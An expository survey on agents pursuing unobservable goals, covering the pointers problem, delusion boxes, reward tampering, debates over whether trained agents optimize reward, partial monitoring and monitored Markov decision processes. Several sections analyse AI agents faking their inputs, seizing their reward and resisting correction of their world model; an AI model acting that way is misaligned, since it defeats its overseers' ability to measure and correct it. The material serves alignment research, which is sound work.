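Saying that the ranking missed something assumes that there was a true value to miss, and sometimes there may not be one. Suppose someone wants ghosts to really be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to the variable "happiness of ghosts," and it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is the general problem of finding what in the world, if anything, corresponds to a latent variable in somebody's model.

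Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, agrees that in the case as Wentworth first described it, nobody needs to worry about the ghosts' happiness if there are no ghosts, but proposes a harder case. Imagine people who try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep these values and drop the explanation. They might drop every value they had explained by ghosts and live for dancing and physical pleasure. Or they might try to separate the values they would have had anyway from those that the belief had warped. A helper that could predict their reaction could adapt to it, but they might not trust their first reaction, and might want to think carefully before anyone treated it as their answer.

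Demski's other example is depression. Many psychologists believe it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, though people talk about it as a single hidden condition. Suppose people who could not grasp the detailed account asked for help from an AI system that had only that account, with no variable for depression. The system might persuade everyone that depression had been cured when it had not. It might also use the cruder human model and treat people less well than it could. Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the system should not just act on the least bad one.

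He proposes looking at the problem from the perspective of the people who want help. They may have good reason to believe that somebody else's estimates of depression follow the truth more closely than their own, such as those of a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. People should look for a correlation between the helper's estimate and the true value, because a helper could produce a correlation with their own estimate by fooling them.

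They still rely on a belief, because the psychiatrist could be a fraud. But checking whether a judge is reliable is sometimes easier than checking the case at hand, because the judge has a record of many cases, and in some of them the truth eventually came out.

An agent can also run into this difficulty on its own, as Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). The agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, or "ontology." If it adopts a better model in which those things do not appear, it can no longer tell what it was trying to achieve. De Blanc suggested matching the states of the new model to states of the old one so that the two models behave as similarly as possible, then using the match to assign the old utilities to the new states. The change from coins to electronic money would be a mild crisis of this kind. People who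 wanted coins had little trouble wanting a bank balance instead, because it buys the same things. The ghosts have no such replacement, because nothing in the new model does what they were supposed to do.

### Three designs and a delusion box

The difference between achieving a goal and believing it achieved matters in practice for an agent that can alter its own inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine such an agent with a "delusion box" between it and the world. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program $d$ to the box. The world produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first, the program passes each observation through unchanged, but the agent can rewrite it to show itself whatever it likes.

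Suppose a machine runs the umbrella stall and sees its profits only through a box like this. It expects to make $300 next week if it works. It could also do nothing all week and program the box to show $5,000. Here is how three designs would score the two plans:

| What the machine maximizes | Score for working | Score for faking |
|---|---|---|
| The profit figure it receives | 300 | 5,000 |
| A function of all the figures it has received | 300 | 5,000 |
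| The profit it infers from the figures and its own actions | 300 | 0 |

A reinforcement learning agent has the first design if it maximizes the reward it receives. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of the box, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent gets the full reward of 1 whenever the box is real. Working is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if work would bring the full reward in a world without the box. So the agent will use the box if

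$$P > P\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.8$, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored enough to become that sure.

The second design gives the agent a utility function to apply to its history, rather than a reward to collect. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) calls this design "observation-utility maximization" and argues that agents that maximize expected reward will often work against the people who built them. Demski explains that an observation-utility maximizer has no reason to seize its reward button, because it evaluates plans with its utility function before acting, and holding down the button does not make a bad plan score well.

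But the agent's observations may still come through the box. Ring and Orseau consider a goal-seeking agent whose utility depends only on its observations, and which values success half as much for each step of delay. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to obtain the right observations by work and three to fake them. Faking is worth at least $P \times 2^{-3}$ and working at most $2^{-10}$, so the agent will use the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, which is less than 1%. It will also damage itself more than the reward-maximizing agent does, because it has to replace what it sees of the world, while the reward-maximizing agent can fake its reward and leave its other inputs alone.

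Only one of the four kinds of agent in the paper, the one that seeks knowledge, avoids using the box constantly. It values observations it could not have predicted, and a program it wrote itself can provide few of those. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" because not all are rigorous theorems.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed the third design. The agent first learns a model of the world from its observations and actions, then applies its utility function to the state that the model infers. He got the idea partly from thinking about his dogs. He could not see or hear them, so he judged that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Because he wanted them to be well, he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

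One of his two examples amounts to guessing the position of a switch, which stays the same for four steps and is then reset at random. At each step, the agent scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It sees the switch through an input that it can overwrite. While it watches the switch, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.875. Overwriting the input can make what it sees match every guess, but the score depends on the actual switch and would fall to 0.5, so the agent leaves the input alone.

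This works only if the agent knows that there is a switch behind the input. Hibbard gives it a training period to learn this. The agent overwrites the input for a step or two and then stops, and the input returns to its earlier value, so something other than the input must have kept that value in the meantime. In his other example, the success condition never appears in the inputs, and the agent has to infer it from two variables that do. He proves that this agent will not fake its inputs either. He notes that this does not contradict Ring and Orseau, because their result concerns utility functions that depend only on observations.

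Hibbard acknowledges that two examples are not a general proof. Both reward the agent for guessing something that keeps changing unpredictably, so it always has a use for accurate inputs. He points out that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. Faking its inputs would then neither help nor harm it.

A designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. "John Smith is healthy" is usable only if the agent's model comes to represent both John Smith and his health. If the model is wrong, the agent may fail even without faking success. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

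Hibbard shows that an agent able to rewrite its own program would not choose to get around the third design by giving itself a utility function that counted faked profits. He assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor change the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent evaluates the change with its present utility function, and by that function a successor content with faked profits would do worse because it would stop earning real ones.

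### Which designs gain from faking

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal diagrams to work out when an agent could gain from interfering with its reward. An arrow in a diagram means that one thing may influence another. The agent can gain by influencing something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent has such a chain through its inputs, because an action can change how observations relate to the world, which changes the observations, which changes the reward. Since arrows show only possible influences, the chain means that the agent may have a reason to tamper, not that it must.

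They illustrate this with a small grid on which the agent is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of that area. Whenever it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there, like a picture taped to the lens of a camera. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

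The fakes also make it harder for the agent to see where it is going, so an agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tamper with that camera without obscuring its own view, so it has more to gain from tampering.

In principle, a designer can fix the second design by making the utility function depend on actions as well as observations. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards only that way of acting and so never rewards faking. On the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. They admit that this is not much use, because a designer who knew the right steps could simply program them. A useful function would have to recognize success by routes the designer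 had not thought of and distinguish them from fakes.

They also examine Hibbard's proposal, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs. Fake diamonds would no longer help an agent that knew they were fake. But such an agent might change the model that produces its beliefs, or try to stop people from changing it. An agent that plans as though its present model will guide all its later actions has no reason to influence later models. An agent that considers how a different model would change its actions may have a reason to keep its present one, even when people want to correct it. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

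The reward function also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behavior in the other. And if no observation the agent could make would reveal where the diamonds are, its beliefs will not contain that information, so no reward function can extract it. The third design removes the gain from faking, but somebody still has to make sure the agent can find out whether it has succeeded.

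### Does a trained agent want its reward?

Ring and Orseau's first agent maximizes reward by definition. In practice, people train agents with rewards, and Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that such agents will probably not care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which use rewards to adjust an agent's behavior directly, without building a model of the world for planning.

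Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and these were probably about trash. Later, the robot learns that the button changes it, and considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again. But nothing in its training has made it want that, and if it wants trash put away, it has a reason not to become something that only presses buttons.

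Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing reward optimizers, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Training also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

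Mathematical results guarantee that some learning methods end up with the behavior that maximizes reward. Turner thinks these results do not apply here, because they require more exploration than a real agent could survive. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

None of this refutes Ring and Orseau's argument, because they modeled their agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward and that no computer could fully run. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but he doubts that trained systems resemble it.

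Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor the first approach. He thought incomplete exploration would prevent this only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

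Steven Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward and task completion occur together in the first examples, the agent may come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task done, and can by then understand its situation, it may avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. But Byrnes would have claimed only that a trained agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward.

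Lukas Finnveden found Byrnes's account plausible where reward and task differ only in rare and extreme cases, such as the AI seizing control of the reward. He found it less plausible where small differences are always present. For example, a system that learns from human ratings might almost always earn slightly more reward by working out which action the rater would score highest. Byrnes answered that other features of the training method could outweigh a slight advantage in reward.

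Finnveden's case seems more ordinary, since people who rate work make small mistakes all the time. Turner concedes that broad training may strengthen thoughts about reward. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, the two tasks have little in common except that both bring a reward. But he notes that such training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded tasks, and the exchange does not settle how often it would produce a reward optimizer.

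If Turner is right about the robot, it wants the trash to be in the can, and a picture of a full can would not satisfy it. But the robot still has to use its camera to judge whether the trash is there, so it could mistake a picture for the real thing and stop work too soon, as the stall owner did because of the ledger.

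## When unseen success can be learned from signals

The owner of the umbrella stall stopped $500 short because her ledger left out a bill, and one season gave her little chance to discover the mistake. Someone who makes the same kind of decision thousands of times has a better chance of learning from other signals which decisions tend to turn out well, even if they never find out how any one decision turned out. Whether they can learn this depends on how the signals are related to success. Learning theorists have worked out exactly when it is possible for a simple kind of repeated decision called a *partial monitoring game*.

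A spam filter sends each email to the inbox or the spam folder, and every mistake causes the recipient $1 worth of annoyance. A partial monitoring game describes this problem with two tables, which the filter is given at the start. The *loss matrix* $L$ gives the loss $L_{ao}$ from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $o$. Here, the outcome is whether the email is spam or wanted. The *feedback matrix* $\Phi$ gives the signal $\Phi_{ao}$ that the filter receives. An opponent secretly fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first email arrives. The filter then acts $n$ times, and each time it observes the signal but not the loss.

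Here are three versions of the game. In the first, recipients mark any spam they find in the inbox but never look in the spam folder. In the second, they mark nothing, but the filter can pay $c$ dollars for feedback on an email. In the third, the filter gets no feedback.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if wanted | Signal in game 1 | Signal in game 2 | Signal in game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | 0 | 1 | None | None | None |
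| Inbox | 1 | 0 | Spam or wanted | None | None |
| Ask the recipient | $c$ | $c$ | Not available | Spam or wanted | Not available |

The filter's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action. Suppose the filter can't ask, and 600 of 1,000 emails are spam. Sending everything to the spam folder would cost $400, so a filter that made 450 mistakes has a regret of $50.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a classification of all such games with finitely many actions and outcomes, which several groups had been piecing together for about a decade. Let $R_n^*$ be the smallest expected regret that any learner can guarantee against every sequence of $n$ outcomes. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, there are only four possibilities:

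$$R_n^* \approx \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if one action is best whatever the outcomes are,}\\ \sqrt{n} & \text{if the game is locally observable,}\\ n^{2/3} & \text{if it is globally but not locally observable,}\\ n & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a million emails, the last three come to about $1,000, $10,000 and $1,000,000. If regret grows as $\sqrt n$ or $n^{2/3}$, the average regret per email shrinks toward zero as more emails arrive, so the filter eventually does about as well as the best single action without ever seeing a loss. If regret is proportional to $n$, the average does not shrink, and the filter keeps doing worse than that action.

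### Comparing actions without seeing how they did

The two kinds of observability concern differences between losses. A filter can choose the better folder without knowing the loss from either one. Suppose a fault in the mail server also annoys the recipient by some unknown amount each day, whichever folder the filter uses. The filter can then never work out its total loss, but it may still be able to work out which folder leads to a smaller loss.

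A game is *globally observable* if the filter can compute these differences from signals. For each pair of actions $a$ and $b$ that might be worth choosing between, there must be a function $v$ of actions and signals such that, for every outcome $o$,

$$\sum_k v(k,\Phi_{ko}) = L_{ao}-L_{bo},$$

where the sum runs over all the actions $k$. Let $a$ be the spam folder and $b$ the inbox. The difference on the right is −1 for spam and +1 for a wanted email.

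In the first game, $v$ can be −1 when the filter uses the inbox and learns the email was spam, +1 when it uses the inbox and learns the email was wanted, and 0 otherwise. In the second game, the same numbers work for the answers to questions. In the third, every action produces the same signal for both outcomes, so the sum on the left is one fixed number and can't equal both −1 and +1.

The filter takes only one action per email, so it never has all the terms of the sum at once. It can still estimate the sum by choosing its actions at random. If it asks about each email with probability 1/10, it can multiply every answer by ten and count the emails it didn't ask about as zero. The average will then be right in expectation, though it will vary more than if the filter had asked every time.

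The third game really is hopeless because the filter receives no information, so its guesses can't depend on the outcomes. If it would make $w$ mistakes on average when every email is spam, it would make $n-w$ when every email is wanted. One of these is at least $n/2$, while the best single action would have made no mistakes. No strategy can guarantee fewer mistakes on average than tossing a coin for each email.

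A rough calculation explains the gap between the other two rates. Suppose emails arrive at random and one folder costs $\Delta$ dollars less per email than the other. As in an opinion poll, the filter needs about $1/\Delta^2$ informative signals to detect a difference of that size. In the first game, it gets these signals by using the inbox, which costs at most $\Delta$ more per email than the better folder, so learning costs about $1/\Delta$ in total. If it instead used the wrong folder throughout, it would lose $n\Delta$. The smaller of these two amounts is largest when $\Delta=1/\sqrt n$, where both equal $\sqrt n$.

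In the second game, where $c=0.75$, a question costs 75 cents, and a guess costs about 50 cents on average when the folders are nearly equal. Each question therefore costs about 25 cents more than a guess, however small $\Delta$ is, and learning costs roughly $1/\Delta^2$. The smaller of $1/\Delta^2$ and $n\Delta$ is largest when $\Delta=n^{-1/3}$, where both equal $n^{2/3}$.

This is the distinction between local and global observability. Two actions are neighbors if they can tie for best and a small shift in the outcomes can then make either one better. A game is *locally observable* if the filter can compare neighbors using only those two actions, or others that are also best whenever the two are tied. The inbox qualifies in the first game because it is one of the two neighbors, but asking at 75 cents doesn't because it is never the best action.

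### When the look is cheap

The price of a question can affect how fast regret grows, as well as its size. If asking costs 25 cents, it is the best action whenever between 25% and 75% of the emails are spam. The filter then has to compare asking with either the spam folder or the inbox, and asking gives it the information to do so. Regret grows as $\sqrt n$ instead of $n^{2/3}$. If asking is free, the filter can ask every time and have no regret.

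*Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) uses this game with $c=1/4$ to show a flaw in some earlier learning methods. An unsure filter might hedge by splitting emails evenly between the folders at random. It would lose 50 cents per email on average and learn nothing, whereas asking would cost 25 cents per email and reveal the answers.

If asking costs exactly 50 cents, it ties with guessing when exactly half the emails are spam and is worse otherwise. Earlier versions of the classification left out games with an action like this, one that is never the only best choice but can still be informative. Lattimore and Szepesvári's 2018 paper added those games, and the regret in this one also grows like $\sqrt n$.

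The theorem assumes that the filter is given the meaning of every signal and the severity of every mistake in advance, whereas someone who wants to make money usually has to work these out. It also assumes that the filter's action on one email doesn't affect what it can do or observe later. And it compares the filter with the best single action, which may not be very good.

Real filters can use the text of each email, so they can do better than sending everything to one folder. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, study games in which the learner sees such information before it acts. The $\sqrt n$ and $n^{2/3}$ rates still hold, at least when the learner's set of possible models includes the true one.

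One of their examples is a service with a cheap language model and an expensive one. It can serve the cheap model's answer, which costs nothing if right and more than 1 if wrong, or pay 1 to query the expensive model. Only the query reveals whether the cheap answer was right, as in the first email game. But "right" here means agreeing with the expensive model, whose answers Balagopalan and colleagues assume are correct. If both models make the same mistake, the service will record a false success, and changing when it queries the expensive model won't correct it.

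### Rewards that an experiment could reveal

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, studies a setting in which actions do have lasting effects. She starts from the premise that agents often care about things they don't perceive. For example, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She usually won't see the result when it happens, and she may never see it.

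If the reward depends on a hidden state of the world, the agent may be unable to infer that state. Kosoy gives a small example. The agent starts in a state worth 1/2, and at every step it takes one of two actions. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It receives the same observation whatever happens, so it never gets any evidence about which action is better. The failure isn't due to an unclear goal or an irreversible mistake, because the agent knows what each state is worth and can always switch to the other action later.

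Suppose the agent thinks both possibilities are equally likely and counts a reward $k$ steps ahead at $0.9^k$ of its value. It expects a reward of 1/2 at every step, for a total of $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$. An agent that knew the right action after the first step would expect $0.5+0.9/(1-0.9)=9.5$, so not knowing it lowers the expected total by 4.5.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by replacing the unseen reward with the agent's own estimate of it. This gives the right expected total, 5, but reduces the measured regret to zero. The estimate is 1/2 in every state, so even an agent that always took the right action would score only 5. The ignorant agent would appear to be doing as well as possible while getting barely half of what it could.

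To fix this, Kosoy assigns rewards only to states that the agent could in principle tell apart. An *instrumental state* is a set of predictions that gives the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow each course of action. Two situations with the same predictions count as one state, so they must have the same reward. With two actions, two possible observations and one step to go, a state is a pair of probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a beep after pulling the left lever and an 80% chance after pulling the right one.

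The welfare of people in Africa can be a reward of this kind, because Alice could go and look. Kosoy contrasts it with the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster, which can't be such a reward because the monster's existence makes no difference to anything. The happiness of ghosts would be ruled out for the same reason if ghosts leave no trace.

She also requires the reward function $R$ to change smoothly as the predictions change, and to satisfy

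$$R(p\mu+(1-p)\nu)=pR(\mu)+(1-p)R(\nu)$$

for any two states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $p$. If a coin toss decides between $\mu$ and $\nu$, no experiment can distinguish this from a single state whose predictions are the average of theirs. The reward must therefore be the average too, or it would depend on something unobservable.

Kosoy then proves that every reward of this kind comes with an experiment. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a score $r(h)$ for each possible record $h$ of what happened. The expected score equals the reward:

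$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}[r(h)].$$

Conversely, every experiment with bounded scores defines a reward of this kind. So if a goal meets her conditions, some procedure gives an unbiased estimate of success, even though no single observation shows success directly.

"Unbiased" means only that the scores would average out to the reward if the agent could repeat the experiment from the same state. A single score may be far off, and for rewards between 0 and 1 the theorem allows scores anywhere from −2 to 2. The score also estimates the reward in the state where the experiment began, and the experiment may have changed that state.

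### The shuttered box

Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, a stock character in discussions of AI risk who wants only as many paperclips as possible. Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms and mice that run around and wreck things. Levers on the outside control the arms, and sounds from the box give some idea of what is happening inside. Clippy can open a shutter to see how the metal is shaped, but this makes the arms thrash and ruin it.

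Clippy has to open the shutter to learn which levers make paperclips, but if it opens the shutter all the time, there will be no paperclips. The best policy is to open it now and then while learning and otherwise keep it shut, even though Clippy will never see the paperclips made while it is shut. Businesses face milder versions of this problem. For example, a manager who interrupts staff every hour to ask whether they are cheerful will soon make them less cheerful.

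Sometimes an agent can see everything around it but not the reward. Kosoy imagines a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see the color and position of every ball, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some.

She proves a bound on regret for cases like this, where the agent sees the state but has to learn what it is worth. Let $\gamma$ be the factor by which the agent discounts each further step of delay. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, some policy keeps the average regret per step below a constant times

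$$\sqrt[3]{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}.$$

If $n=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, its total regret grows like $n^{2/3}$, ignoring the logarithm. The email game with the 75-cent question has the same rate, as expected, since in both the learner may have to stop doing its job to check on it. The constant includes the cube root of a sum of two times, one of which is the longest expected duration of an experiment, so doubling that duration raises the bound by at most about 26%. Kosoy doesn't rule out that a cleverer agent could beat the bound. She also assumes that there are no traps, which are mistakes the agent can never recover from.

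Making money fits this framework only partly. If the stall owner forgets a loan, the lender will eventually ask for the money, so the debt affects what she will observe and belongs to her instrumental state. But if her ledger burns, there may be no trace left of the $1,000 she started with, and without that figure she can't tell whether she made money. Kosoy calls a reward *semi-instrumental* if it depends on the agent's past observations and actions as well as the present state. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, as long as it remembers its whole history.

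Goals that outlive the agent are harder to accommodate. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by blocking bullets with its own body. If its destruction is represented in the simplest way, the robot observes nothing afterward, whether the person lives or dies. The two futures are then the same instrumental state, so the robot can't prefer one to the other. Yet a parent who buys life insurance evidently cares what happens after their own death. Kosoy could allow such preferences by letting rewards be unobservable again, but she would lose any guarantee that the agent learns. She thinks it more promising to have the agent consult an advisor who knows about some of the traps.

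### Rewards behind a monitor

Another approach modifies the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. In the standard model, each action yields a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version that keeps the reward but adds a mechanism that determines when the agent can observe it.

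A monitored Markov decision process adds a *monitor*, which has states and actions of its own. At each step the environment produces a reward $r^e$, and the monitor either passes it on or replaces it with the symbol $\bot$, meaning "unobserved." The agent may also receive a monitor reward $r^m$, which is negative if the agent is penalized for being monitored. The agent aims to maximize the total of $r^e+r^m$ over time, with later rewards discounted, and every $r^e$ counts whether or not the agent saw it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but its task hasn't changed, because the supervisor would still have given the same ones.

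A check may now take planning, unlike the filter's questions. The agent may have to walk across a building to switch on a camera, or fetch a measuring device before it starts work.

Optimistic exploration, a common method, fails here. An optimistic learner starts with a high estimate for anything it hasn't tested, tries it, and lowers the estimate if the result is disappointing. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) puts such a learner in a corridor with a small coin at the left end, near where it starts, and a large coin at the far right. The learner sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Without the button, it takes the small coin but doesn't see the reward, so it doesn't lower its estimate. It continues to rate both coins highly and to prefer the nearer one. It never pushes the button because it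 expects only the penalty from doing so. An optimistic spam filter would avoid the 75-cent question for the same reason.

The best policy for a sufficiently patient agent is to take the large coin without pushing the button. But to learn this, the agent has to push the button at least once, which is a mistake under that policy. Adding visible penalties for distance from the large coin doesn't help, because the agent can stop the penalties sooner by taking the small coin.

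Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploring from collecting reward. At step $t$, their agent finds the state and action it has tried together least often, say $N$ times, and goes to try them if $(\log t)/N$ exceeds a threshold. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, $\log t$ only doubles, so the number of tries the rule requires also only doubles. The agent never stops exploring, but exploring takes up a shrinking share of its time. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent ends up with the best policy, assuming that it can get from any state to any other, that every reward is visible under some circumstances, and that the monitor is truthful.

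### Assuming the worst about what nobody sees

In many real tasks, the agent never sees some of the rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues mention supervisors who are never available in the evening and instruments that cover only part of a site. They call a monitored process *unsolvable* if it has even one reward that the agent can never observe, because the agent can't rule out that this reward is the best or the worst.

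Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, define the terms by what the agent should do. A process is solvable if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent could observe, unsolvable if no policy is, and hopeless if every policy is best under some such function. This seems the better definition, because an unseen reward doesn't matter if the agent should act the same way whatever its value.

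For unsolvable cases, Kazemipour and colleagues adopt a rule from the original work on monitored processes. The agent should assume that every reward it can never observe is as low as possible, then choose the best policy under that assumption. Suppose that going up leads to gold bars and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. The agent therefore assumes that left leads to a snake and goes up for the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

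The rule gives an agent a way to act without knowledge, but the agent will never see what it loses by following it. The rule suits a surgical robot better than a prospector, who would have to treat every unexplored valley as empty or worse. Somebody must also know how bad the worst possible reward is.

A learner can't apply the rule from the start, because it hasn't observed any rewards yet and would avoid everything. Kazemipour and colleagues' program therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, it tries to see rewards it hasn't seen before. In "optimize" episodes, it pursues reward and assumes the worst about any rewards it still hasn't seen.

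To decide where looking might still be worthwhile, the program calculates an upper limit on its chance of seeing a reward after $N$ tries without success. The limit is $1-e^{-\beta/N}$, where $\beta$ sets the confidence level. With $\beta=3$, or about 95% confidence, the limit is 26% after ten failures and 3% after a hundred. The program gives less and less priority to places where it never sees a reward, though it can't establish that there is none to see.

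Kazemipour and colleagues prove that the number of steps on which the program does noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy has an upper limit proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest nonzero chance of observing any given reward. If that chance is 1 in 20, the limit is 20 times what it would be if every observable reward always showed up. They also show, in a simpler setting, that essentially no learner can avoid this dependence on $1/\rho$.

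They tested the program against the method of Parisi and colleagues on 48 benchmark tasks. It did significantly better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. In one test, a grid contained gold bars worth 0.1, a treasure chest worth 1, a snake worth −10, and some squares whose rewards were never visible. A button switched on the monitor, which then subtracted 0.2 from the program's reward at each step. The program learned to go to the treasure, avoid the unseen squares and switch the monitor off. It did so even when the monitor showed rewards only 5% of the time, though much more slowly. When the researchers told it in advance how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

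The older method kept visiting the unseen squares, which was a mistake because they were worth −10. But −10 was also the lowest possible reward, so the pessimistic assumption was true in this test. The program that made this assumption would have avoided those squares even if they had held treasure. Kazemipour and colleagues also point out that the older method starts from random guesses about rewards, and that starting from pessimistic ones would eventually lead it to the same policy. Its failure on this task was therefore partly due to its initial settings.

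### Guessing from similar cases

People assume that what they haven't checked resembles what they have, and rarely treat all of it as the worst case. Mohammedalamen and Bowling gave this ability to a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room of 10 by 10 squares. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry or partly dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than $10^{18}$ possible states, too many for the robot to learn about one by one.

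In the first experiment, the robot could ask for monitoring, which subtracted 0.2 from its reward for each monitored step. The experiment compared three ways of handling rewards the robot didn't see. One version used a neural network, trained on the rewards it did see, to predict the others. It soon learned to water the plants without asking for monitoring. A second version counted unseen rewards as zero. It asked for monitoring all the time, because watering a dry plant then scored 0.8 with monitoring and zero without it. A third version, which learned only from steps where it saw the reward, asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant.

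Next, the researchers monitored only the left half of the room, and the robot could not change this. The problem is formally unsolvable because no observation could show whether plants on the right need water. The robot watered them anyway, and earned about as much there as on the left.

The robot succeeded because the plants in both halves were alike, which the signals didn't establish. When the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. The cacti looked different, but nothing the robot had seen indicated that the difference mattered. It couldn't learn from the mistake because it never saw the penalty.

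In a last experiment, the researchers showed the robot ordinary plants and cacti in the monitored half, and added unfamiliar plants to the other half. They trained 500 networks to predict rewards, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions tend to be similar for familiar plants and differ for unfamiliar ones, so the spread is a rough measure of uncertainty. For a cautious robot, the researchers drew ten networks at a time and adjusted the robot's policy to do well according to the five that predicted the lowest rewards, or only the lowest one.

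The ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about 4.0 times per episode, compared with 3.3 times for familiar plants in the monitored half, though the first average is very uncertain (95% interval 0.8 to 8.0). Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that the network treated this plant as a kind of super-plant because its code was the exact opposite of the code for a cactus. Both cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often as the ordinary robot did, while watering familiar plants 16% to 30% more. This caution would save the unfamiliar plants if they were like cacti but kill them if they needed a lot of water, and the robot would receive the same signals either way.

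### When the monitor lies

All the guarantees for monitored processes assume a *truthful* monitor, one that shows either the actual reward or $\bot$. Kazemipour and colleagues note that a monitor could otherwise return any number, such as a constant 0. An agent that receives $\bot$ can detect that the reward is missing, so it can look elsewhere or assume the worst. A false 0 would be worse, because the agent would record it as an observation and become more confident each time it saw another. The worst-case rule wouldn't help, because it applies only to rewards the agent has never seen.

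The harm from false signals depends on whether the errors favor one side. In the email game with the 75-cent question, if 60% of the emails are spam and recipients answer wrongly about a random 10% of all emails, they will report 58% as spam. The filter will still choose the spam folder, but it will take longer to reach the same confidence.

Suppose instead that recipients recognize every wanted email but mistake a third of the spam for wanted email. They will report only 40% of emails as spam, so the filter will learn to send everything to the inbox. It will make 60 mistakes per 100 emails when it could have made 40. More questions will only strengthen the evidence for this wrong choice. The filter's regret will grow by $20 per 100 emails for as long as it runs, the same linear rate as in the game with no signals, and the questions will add to the cost.

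Nobody has to intend the deception. The recipients answer honestly, and the filter doesn't tamper with its inputs as the agents with delusion boxes did. A security expert could expose the error by examining 100 of the emails, but only if the expert could recognize the spam that fooled the recipients.

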